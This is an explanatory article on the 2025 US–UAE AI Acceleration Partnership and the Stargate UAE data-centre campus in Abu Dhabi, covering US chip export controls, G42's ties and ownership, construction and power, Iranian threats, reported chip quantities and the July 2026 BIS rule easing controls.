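# The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi

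## What did the United States and the UAE agree in May 2025, and why?

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is a framework agreement on artificial intelligence between the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled it in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. In outline, the UAE gets access to advanced American AI chips and in return promises to guard them and to invest in data centres in the United States. The centrepiece is the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned complex of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a power capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project and is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

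The UAE wanted the best AI processors, which were American and which it had needed US permission to buy since 2023. It had the capital for very large data centres, and had appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and founded an AI university in 2019. *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, a report in the Middle Eastern business publication MEED, described a fear that the export controls could stifle the country's whole AI strategy. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists several US aims, including new markets for American chips and cloud services, Gulf money for American AI, and a region whose digital infrastructure would run on American equipment instead of Chinese.

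### Why the chips needed permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it did so because developers train advanced AI models on these chips, and such models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

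Chinese companies can get around a ban on chip sales to China by obtaining the chips through another country, or by renting access over the internet to chips in a third country. Export officials call the first practice diversion, and often use the word for the second as well. In August 2023 Reuters reported that the US government had told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to obtain licences for some sales of its A100 and H100 processors to certain countries in the Middle East. That October BIS turned the instruction into a general rule, which by CSET's count extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

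BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and it applied the new licence requirement to all of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a lawyers' briefing from the time, the UAE was in D:4, a group that exists because of concerns about missile technology. From 17 November 2023, anyone sending advanced AI chips to the UAE therefore needed an export licence, which is BIS's permission to ship a controlled item to a stated recipient.

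BIS adopted a presumption of approval for countries outside the arms-embargoed group, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country such as China. The UAE's licences still took months of bargaining, mostly over G42.

### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 was founded in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the company and is its controlling shareholder. The American private equity firm Silver Lake holds a stake, as does the state-owned investor Mubadala. The boundary between the company and the government is therefore unclear. When the Commerce Department announced the campus, it quoted Sheikh Tahnoon for the Emirati side, in his role as head of a government council on AI.

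American officials worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies. G42 used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group under US sanctions, and worked on genetics and COVID-19 testing with the Chinese genomics company BGI. A fund associated with G42 also held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for export controls on G42. The next month G42 announced that it had sold its investments in China.

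Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, for a minority stake and a board seat that went to its president, Brad Smith. The investment came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the contract is between Microsoft and G42, though both governments were involved in the negotiations. According to Chavez, it commits the companies to US export law and to safeguards against diversion, and sets up a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet every quarter. It also provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London. In September 2024 Washington approved advanced chips for a UAE facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings.

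Accounts differ on why G42 dropped its Chinese partners. Chavez says the company removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings voluntarily, under geopolitical pressure but not as part of the Microsoft contract. Sam Winter-Levy (2025), in a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary titled *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, writes that G42 divested, removed Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner "in exchange for access to Nvidia chips". These accounts are compatible, since no contract seems to have required the break with China, but G42 was unlikely to get its chips without it. The May 2025 framework would repeat that exchange between governments and on a far larger scale.

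### The rule that never took effect

Officials in the Biden administration thought the G42 negotiation had gone well but did not want to repeat it country by country. In January 2025 they issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to American chips, and adversaries would have had almost none. Everyone else, including the UAE, fell into the middle tier, with a national ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027 that a country could double by reaching an agreement with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to keep a running tally for each country in units of processing power, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

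The ceiling had exceptions. Winter-Levy gives G42 as an example of a company that could have applied for its own trusted status, with much higher limits, in return for verifiable security commitments and assurances about human rights. American cloud companies could also have built in the UAE, but each would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A very large American-run campus in Abu Dhabi would have been difficult to fit within the 7 percent limit.

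Nvidia and Oracle, both now partners in Stargate UAE, lobbied hard against the rule. They had a clear commercial interest, but they also made the strategic argument that countries tired of American paperwork would buy from China. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet export AI chips in significant quantities, so the United States could safely set conditions.

The Trump administration sided with the companies. On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule's main requirements were due to take effect two days later, on the day of the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and it promised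 a replacement.

The rescission removed the ceiling but left the 2023 licence requirement in place. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice of a later rule, confirms that BIS continued to enforce that requirement for countries in group D:4. The UAE stayed in that group until July 2026. So when the two presidents met, American law did not limit how many chips the UAE could have, but the UAE still needed permission for each one.

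### The terms that the governments published

The public terms come from four short official texts that overlap but do not match: a Commerce Department release and a White House fact sheet, both dated 15 May 2025; a notice from the UAE's foreign ministry the next day; and a statement by the UAE's ambassador in Washington on 28 May.

The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the most detail on the campus. G42 is to build 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi and run them with several US companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site, close enough for cloud services to respond quickly. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) presents the same project as an American undertaking, in which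 the US "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a first 1 GW data centre that meets US security standards. Both texts describe the other 4 GW as "planned" but give no date.

The Commerce Department also limited use of the campus, whose computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further, promising that American companies would operate the data centres and sell "American-managed cloud services" across the region. The department did not explain who would approve cloud providers, or whether an Emirati one such as Core42, G42's own cloud business, could qualify. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) refers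 to "approved UAE organizations acquiring regulated U.S. technologies", so the UAE evidently expected some of the chips to go to its own companies.

On security, the UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion" and, according to the White House, to aligning its national security regulations more closely with American ones. The two governments also agreed to work together on stronger know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud provider establishes who is renting its computing power and for what purpose. The only specifics came from Al Otaiba, who said approved Emirati organisations would work inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", with physical and cybersecurity protocols, regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. He did not say who would conduct the audits, how often, or what would happen to an organisation that failed one.

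The investment pledge is the agreement's most clearly measurable term. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Taken literally, this would oblige the UAE to back at least 5 GW of data centres in the United States if the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi is finished. The Diffusion Rule would have kept computing power in the United States by limiting what American companies could build abroad. The pledge serves a similar end by using Emirati money to fund capacity there. But "finance" is vague, and the White House did not specify what share of a project's cost the UAE must pay for the project to count.

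Only the American side put the UAE's promise of matching investments in writing in May 2025. The Emirati ministry referred to a "UAE investment program in digital infrastructure in the US" and Al Otaiba to "dual investments", but neither mentioned equal capacity. Unlike the White House, the ministry said that the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The UAE does not seem to dispute the matching pledge, however. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure.

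The White House presented the AI agreement as support for the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. According to The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*, Trump credited Sheikh Tahnoon with bringing that offer to Washington a few weeks before the visit. The sum is hard to take at face value, because the White House's own fact sheet put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, a fortieth of the pledge. The July 2026 notice in the Federal Register puts Emirati investment at "over $1 trillion" without giving a basis, and that figure presumably includes money the UAE has promised but not yet spent.

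The Emirati ministry announced that a joint working group would be set up within 30 days to implement the framework and monitor progress. The ministry's notice doesn't name any members or require the group to publish anything.

### Chips and China

All four texts omit two of the best-known features of the deal, one of which is the number of chips. The figure of up to 500,000 Nvidia processors a year came from Reuters and other news organisations, and MEED noted at the time that the official American statements did not specify which chips the campus would use.

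The other is China. Press coverage has described an Emirati undertaking to cut AI ties with Chinese companies, but none of the four texts mentions China in connection with AI. Chavez, who worked from official documents and press reports, expected the ban to come through the export licences, with conditions that exclude Chinese technology and personnel and give the United States inspection rights. Those conditions would apply to particular chips, so they would be narrower than a national promise to avoid Chinese AI. Emirati officials have since made their allegiance clear in other ways. Al Otaiba says "We are not hedging" on the UAE Embassy's 2026 web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, though this is a statement of policy that the government could change.

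### Signed, but apparently never published

The White House announced that the two countries had "signed an AI agreement" on 15 May 2025. In *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi*, a report for the Emirati newspaper The National, Combs wrote that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the signing ceremony. Neither government appears to have released the document. BIS justified the July 2026 export rule partly by reference to the framework, but the rule neither quotes the framework nor cites a text.

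It is therefore uncertain whether the agreement is binding, but the published terms give little reason to think so. They contain no penalties or procedure for settling disputes, while the contract between Microsoft and G42 has both. They also don't require the United States to approve any chip exports. The United States could instead rely on its licence requirement, which allowed it to withhold chips until the UAE satisfied it and to attach enforceable conditions to the exports it approved.

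In October 2025, Chavez still described the agreement as preliminary. The UAE had made broad commitments to adopt security protocols compatible with American ones, but the two governments were still negotiating the detailed conditions and how to enforce them. Neither government seems to have announced when those talks ended. In July 2026, BIS referred to the "Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework signed in May 2025", which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) identifies as the Acceleration Partnership.

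## What is being built in Abu Dhabi, and how far has it got?

The UAE–US AI Campus is planned to reach 5 GW. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW computing cluster inside it, though news reports often use that name for the whole project. G42 is building the cluster in five phases, starting with one of 200 megawatts (MW). Work on the first phase began in 2025, and the partners promised to open it in 2026. As of early December 2026, no partner appears to have announced that it is running, and there is little public evidence of construction beyond that phase.

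The partners planned the campus as a single site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), with a science park beside the data centres. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025), a report for The National, gives the area as 19.2 square kilometres, about nine times the size of Monaco. Nobody seems to have explained why the two figures differ.

### Who builds, operates and uses it

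The companies launched Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025, a week after the two presidents unveiled the campus. According to their joint statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems. Cisco provides the network and its "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device each time, even those already inside the network. SoftBank is also a partner, but its role is not stated. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, handles the construction.

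Stargate UAE is named after Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for helping governments build their own AI capacity in coordination with the US government.

The partners have been less clear about who will use the computing power. In May 2025 the Commerce Department reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The Emirati state news agency's account, *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (UAE Embassy, 2025), added "large enterprises". Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the platform would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models. All three descriptions can be true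 if American companies run the machines and sell services to Emirati customers, but the partners have not published how they will divide the capacity between local and foreign users.

Domestic demand could be large. In April 2026 the UAE government set a goal of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Foreign demand is harder to judge. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants AI services to become an Emirati export, but G42's announcement of the project names no overseas customers, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

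*From Oil to AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi as saying in autumn 2025 that the company was "in deep discussions with other hyperscalers from the U.S." about the other 4 GW. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others. Almost a year later, Reuters still named only the partners from the original launch.

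### Cost and financing

OpenAI and G42 gave no price at the launch, but IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) noted that similar projects in the United States cost well over $10 billion. In January 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said the campus would cost more than $30 billion. That was 50 percent above a forecast from the spring of 2025, according to The National (2026).

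Accounts differ on what the $30 billion would buy. Capacity's *UAE’s Stargate AI data centre project to cost over $30bn* (2026) gives it as the cost of a "five-gigawatt Stargate UAE". Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, gives it as the cost of the 1 GW cluster alone. The Reuters account is much more plausible. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and company disclosures to track the project and projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion for the 1 GW cluster. At that rate, the full 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion.

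It is also unclear who is paying. The US Department of Commerce described G42 as the leader of a consortium that would "build and invest", but each partner's share does not appear to be public. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If so, G42 is paying most of the cost, since the chips in an AI data centre usually cost more than the building.

### Power supply

The partners plan to power the campus with nuclear, solar and gas, but in the launch statement they did not say how much each source would supply or whether the campus would need new power stations. Zanon (2026) writes in The National article *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand.

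That estimate can be checked against the UAE's electricity demand in 2025. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites a figure of 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The table shows what each part of the project would use if it ran at full power all year.

| Part of the project | Power | Electricity per year | Share of UAE demand in 2025 |
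|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 1% |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 5% |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 25% |

Data centres do not always run at full load, so actual consumption would be somewhat lower. But it could be higher if the 5 GW counts only the computing equipment and not the cooling, which uses a lot of power in a desert.

Wood Mackenzie forecasts far less data-centre growth than the partners plan. It estimates that the UAE's data centres used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use more than that at full power, so the consultancy seems to expect much of the cluster to be unfinished or lightly used by then. Chambers adds that on more optimistic assumptions, data centres would take a far larger share of electricity demand and might require more gas turbines. That would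 make sense, because AI computing also needs power at night, when solar panels produce none.

The grid may also be a constraint. In the month of the announcement, the UAE's energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, expressed concern that there were "not enough plans or investments to replace the older grid", Argus Media reported. He may have meant power systems in general.

### Construction before the war

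The Commerce Department announced the ground-breaking on 15 May 2025. According to Epoch AI, land clearing for the first two buildings began on 9 June. Epoch expects these buildings, at 100 MW each, to make up the first phase.

By mid-October 2025, G42 reported that the civil and structural work was well advanced, that it had bought all the equipment that takes longest to manufacture, and that the first mechanical systems had reached the site. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, told a trade fair in Dubai that the company was aiming to finish the full 1 GW within three years, which would mean autumn 2028. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) also quotes him as saying that Khazna would spend the next 18 to 24 months building "the first operational campus". That period would end between April and October 2027, well after the official date for the first 200 MW, so he may have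 meant a larger part of the site. According to Varghese, in *New update on Stargate UAE*, a G42 spokesperson was more guarded, saying that neither the rest of the cluster nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion date.

A satellite image from 16 November 2025 shows the two buildings partly constructed. Epoch AI found no clear sign of work on other buildings in the image.

Three weeks later, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of G42 shareholder Mubadala, gave the most precise target. He told a conference that the first 200 MW would be "in place and ready at some point in the third quarter" of 2026. Kamel said more than 5,000 people were working on the site. They had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, and the steelwork weighed one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower.

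### Iranian attacks and the threat to Stargate UAE

War broke out in February 2026. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces, including the UAE. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the company's updates.

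In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a map that purported to show the construction site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war.

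There seem to be no reports of damage to Stargate UAE itself. Still, the war undercut the UAE's reputation for safety, one of its main attractions for foreign companies. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official for the Arabian Peninsula now at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long sold themselves as safe havens.

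### Has the first phase opened?

Emirati officials remained confident in public. On 9 May 2026, Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reported an announcement that the opening was near. Around the same time, the UAE received its first shipment of Nvidia chips under the partnership.

In June the official target changed in both size and date. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), issued after Al Mubarak met the US commerce secretary in Washington, promised the first 500 MW of the campus by the end of the year. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* called those 500 MW the "first phase", a term Al Mubarak had used six months earlier for the first 200 MW.

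The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the satellite evidence. Epoch AI estimates that a 100 MW building takes about a year and a half. Only two buildings were visible in November 2025, so Khazna would have had to take three more from bare ground to operation in about 13 months. Officials may have been counting other data centres, such as the 200 MW expansion that Khazna is building for Microsoft, but they did not say so. By autumn, press reports were using the smaller figure again. In September Reuters described the first 200 MW as due in 2026, and in late October EconoTimes gave the same year and noted that G42 had set no specific date. The third quarter had ended by then, apparently without an opening.

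Some of OpenAI's models already run on chips inside the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported on 2 November that Abu Dhabi officials were piloting them to check food-import applications, with the computing done in Emirati data centres. But the article does not identify which ones, and the UAE had data centres before Stargate, so the pilot is weak evidence that the new cluster is working.

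Epoch AI's entry, last updated on 23 November 2026, lists Stargate UAE as under construction, with a current power of 0 MW. Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operating by 1 December, partly by comparing them with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which had slipped by more than a year and was also due in December. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman data centre, but they were going up faster. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full 1 GW is January 2028, some months earlier than Khazna's own target.

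The entry's 0 MW figure reflects a lack of evidence, as its newest satellite image is a year old. The first phase could have started up without an announcement, but that seems unlikely because the partners eagerly publicised the concrete work.

### The reported redesign

In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. Its six unnamed sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who had heard about the discussions. They said Emirati officials began the review soon after the Iranian attacks started. Four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one large site.

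Two people said the first phase would stay where it is, with changes to protect it from air attack. Most of the dispersal would therefore affect capacity on which construction has not started. Officials were considering putting some data centres underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountain ranges in the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three people said the new design included interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming equipment. One mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

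Reuters described the change as "likely" and could not establish how close the government was to settling on a new master plan. A later headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), presented the change as already happening.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but it did not deny the redesign. It said the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet standards of security and resilience. The two accounts could both be accurate, since construction of the first phase can continue on schedule while officials redesign the rest. OpenAI reported "good progress" without addressing the redesign. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not reply, and SoftBank declined to comment.

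Dispersing the data centres would lose some advantages of a single site, where they can share power lines, cooling and guards, and where short connections between chips make it easier to train a very large model. Distance matters less for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests), which the partners emphasised at the launch. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would affect the project's cost or timetable.

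## How many chips were discussed, and what has Washington approved?

The best-known number in the partnership, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, comes from press reports. The US government seems to have announced only one quantity for an Emirati company, the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips, which it authorised G42 to buy in November 2025. Since July 2026, G42, the UAE government and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, and BIS set no limit on the number. G42's permission lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

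### The reported deal for 500,000 chips a year

In the week of the Abu Dhabi ceremony, the Trump administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), which carried a Bloomberg report. The two sides were still negotiating. Two sources then gave Reuters the same number and described a preliminary agreement that would start in 2025 and run at least through 2027, possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, according to Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest.

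Over three years that comes to 1.5 million chips, of which G42 would get 300,000. Bloomberg's sources also put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 processors over the life of the deal. The two figures are consistent if each new chip counts as three to five H100s. G42's share alone would have been 20 to 30 times the national ceiling in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

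Two news organisations reported the same annual figure, so negotiators were probably discussing it. But both reports described an unfinished deal, and neither government has since confirmed the number. It appears to have been a negotiating figure, since there is no sign that Washington ever made it a quota or a promise.

### How many chips the campus could hold

The market research firm TrendForce estimates that a 72-chip rack of GB300s draws about 140 kW. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could power about 1,430 racks (200,000 kW divided by 140 kW), or about 103,000 chips. The table applies the same calculation to the other quantities.

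| Quantity | Chips | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's November 2025 authorisation | 35,000 | 490 | 68 MW |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 1,390 | 194 MW |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 103,000 | 1,430 | 200 MW |
| Whole reported deal, per year | 500,000 | 6,940 | 972 MW |
| All of Stargate UAE | 514,000 | 7,140 | 1 GW |
| Whole campus | 2.6 million | 35,700 | 5 GW |

The reported chip numbers closely match the building plans. One year of G42's share would nearly fill the first phase, and one year of the whole deal would nearly fill Stargate UAE. At 500,000 chips a year, the full campus would take a little over five years to fill, about the length of a deal running from 2025 to 2030. The match may be a coincidence, and American companies could also have put some of their chips in other Emirati data centres.

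The calculation leaves out cooling and other equipment. If they used a fifth of the power, the first phase would hold about 82,000 chips instead of 103,000. There is also some doubt about what counts as one GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a module that combines one ordinary processor with two AI chips, and a rack of 72 AI chips contains 36 modules. If the US government counted modules, G42's authorisation would cover 70,000 AI chips, which would need about 136 MW.

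### The first licences

The first reported licences under the partnership came in October 2025, five months after the May ceremony, when BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports. TechInformed, relaying Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that the approval followed an Emirati commitment to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. The framework's published terms did not make the chips conditional on matching investment, but Washington seems to have applied that condition in practice.

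These licences went only to American companies such as Oracle. G42 was still negotiating with the Commerce Department, and a spokesperson argued that it had "gold-standard" security against diversion to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The company wanted to own advanced chips as well as house them. Ownership would give G42 more say over who uses the computing power, which an American company decides when the chips belong to Oracle or Microsoft.

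In November 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that licences granted under the Biden administration had allowed the company to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE. Licences issued in September 2025 covered the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300s. A GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100, which dates from 2020, so the second batch contains far fewer than 60,400 physical chips. Microsoft's totals therefore can't be added directly to G42's.

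### G42's authorisation in November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). G42 (2025) welcomed a "pivotal transition from planning to deployment" and said the decision would speed up Stargate UAE.

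The authorisation was a breakthrough for G42, which the October licences had excluded, but the quantity was modest. It was about a third of what the company would have received in one year under the reported deal, and on the simple calculation above it would fill about a third of the first phase. Yet TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that in January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online. He may have been including chips licensed to American partners. Alternatively, the Commerce Department may have counted two-chip modules rather than individual chips, in which case the authorisation would cover most of the first phase once cooling is included.

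### How the July 2026 rule works

The Iran war brought the two governments closer together. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. BIS eased its controls on the UAE effective 10 July 2026, citing the country's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran as one reason, and published the rule four days later. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the change as a boost to relations between the two allies.

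BIS first removed the UAE from country group D:4, the missile-technology group that had brought the country under the 2023 chip controls, and from D:3, a similar group for chemical and biological weapons. It then added the UAE to A:5, a favoured group that also includes India, South Korea and many European countries. These changes opened up more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export certain goods without applying for a licence each time.

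The move to A:5 would also have freed the UAE from the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, because BIS was not enforcing that requirement against countries in the group. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE specifically, so the UAE has the status of a close partner for many goods but not for advanced AI chips.

BIS then exempted chip shipments from needing a licence if the "ultimate consignee" (the party that finally receives the goods abroad) and all "end users" (the parties that receive and use them) are UAE government agencies or companies that BIS has approved to receive such chips. BIS lists the approved parties in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the US export regulations, usually called the approved-entity list. Every end user has to qualify, so an approved company can't act as a front for an unapproved one.

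The list has three parts, which differ in what recipients may get. Some recipients can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers military items, certain commercial satellites and equipment for industries such as oil and nuclear power.

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
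| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies. This exclusion is significant because the state owns many of the country's largest companies. The American companies can use STA partly so they can import security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras.

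The list removes the main licensing obstacle for Stargate UAE. G42 can receive the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle can use them. Khazna, which is building the data centres, is not on the list, and BIS gave blanket approval only to the American companies' subsidiaries. A shipment with Khazna as the ultimate consignee would therefore seem to need a licence, though G42 can presumably avoid this by receiving the chips itself.

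Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within five days of the decision. If the secretary approves, BIS starts the process of amending the list. The Defense Department, which helps review ordinary licence applications, has no stated role. For STA, BIS promised to weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. It did not publish separate criteria for AI chips.

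Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company. MGX is not on the list, so it still needs permission for each export. But BIS has strongly indicated that it will give permission, saying it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers.

BIS noted that companies on the list are not exempt from the rules in Part 744 of the regulations, which require licences for particular uses and users. But there is no limit on the number of chips. Before July 2026, the licences for chip exports gave at least a rough idea of how many Washington was prepared to let into the UAE. Approved companies no longer need those licences, so outsiders will have to rely on company disclosures and estimates.

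### April 2027 and the ownership of G42

BIS gave G42 and Core42 a deadline that it did not give the American companies. Unless BIS issues a further notice, their approval will "automatically expire on April 6, 2027", 270 days after the rule took effect. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply through the ordinary 30-day route to stay on the list.

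BIS did not define a US company. The American part of the list is for companies headquartered in the United States, so moving the head office might be enough, but the term could also require a change of ownership. Press reports have focused on ownership. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

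In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision, and a G42 representative declined to comment. A majority sale would go much further than the stakes Microsoft and Silver Lake already hold. Sheikh Tahnoon would presumably have to give up control of a company at the centre of his country's AI strategy.

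The rule allows G42 to remain an Emirati company and apply for renewed approval to buy chips without a licence after April. Bloomberg goes further than the rule's text in reporting that G42 needs to change its corporate structure to keep doing so. If BIS refused to renew the approval, G42 could still seek individual licences, as it did in 2025. Both options are less attractive than restructuring because G42 is planning data centres that will take years to build, and it can't be sure that future officials will approve the chips for them.

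TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only structure that would not need renewing. That claim is probably too strong. Under the rule, the approval expires automatically unless BIS issues a notice, so G42 would need BIS to act even if it became an American company in time. BIS could also revise the list later. American ownership would make G42's position safer, but its access would still depend on US regulations.

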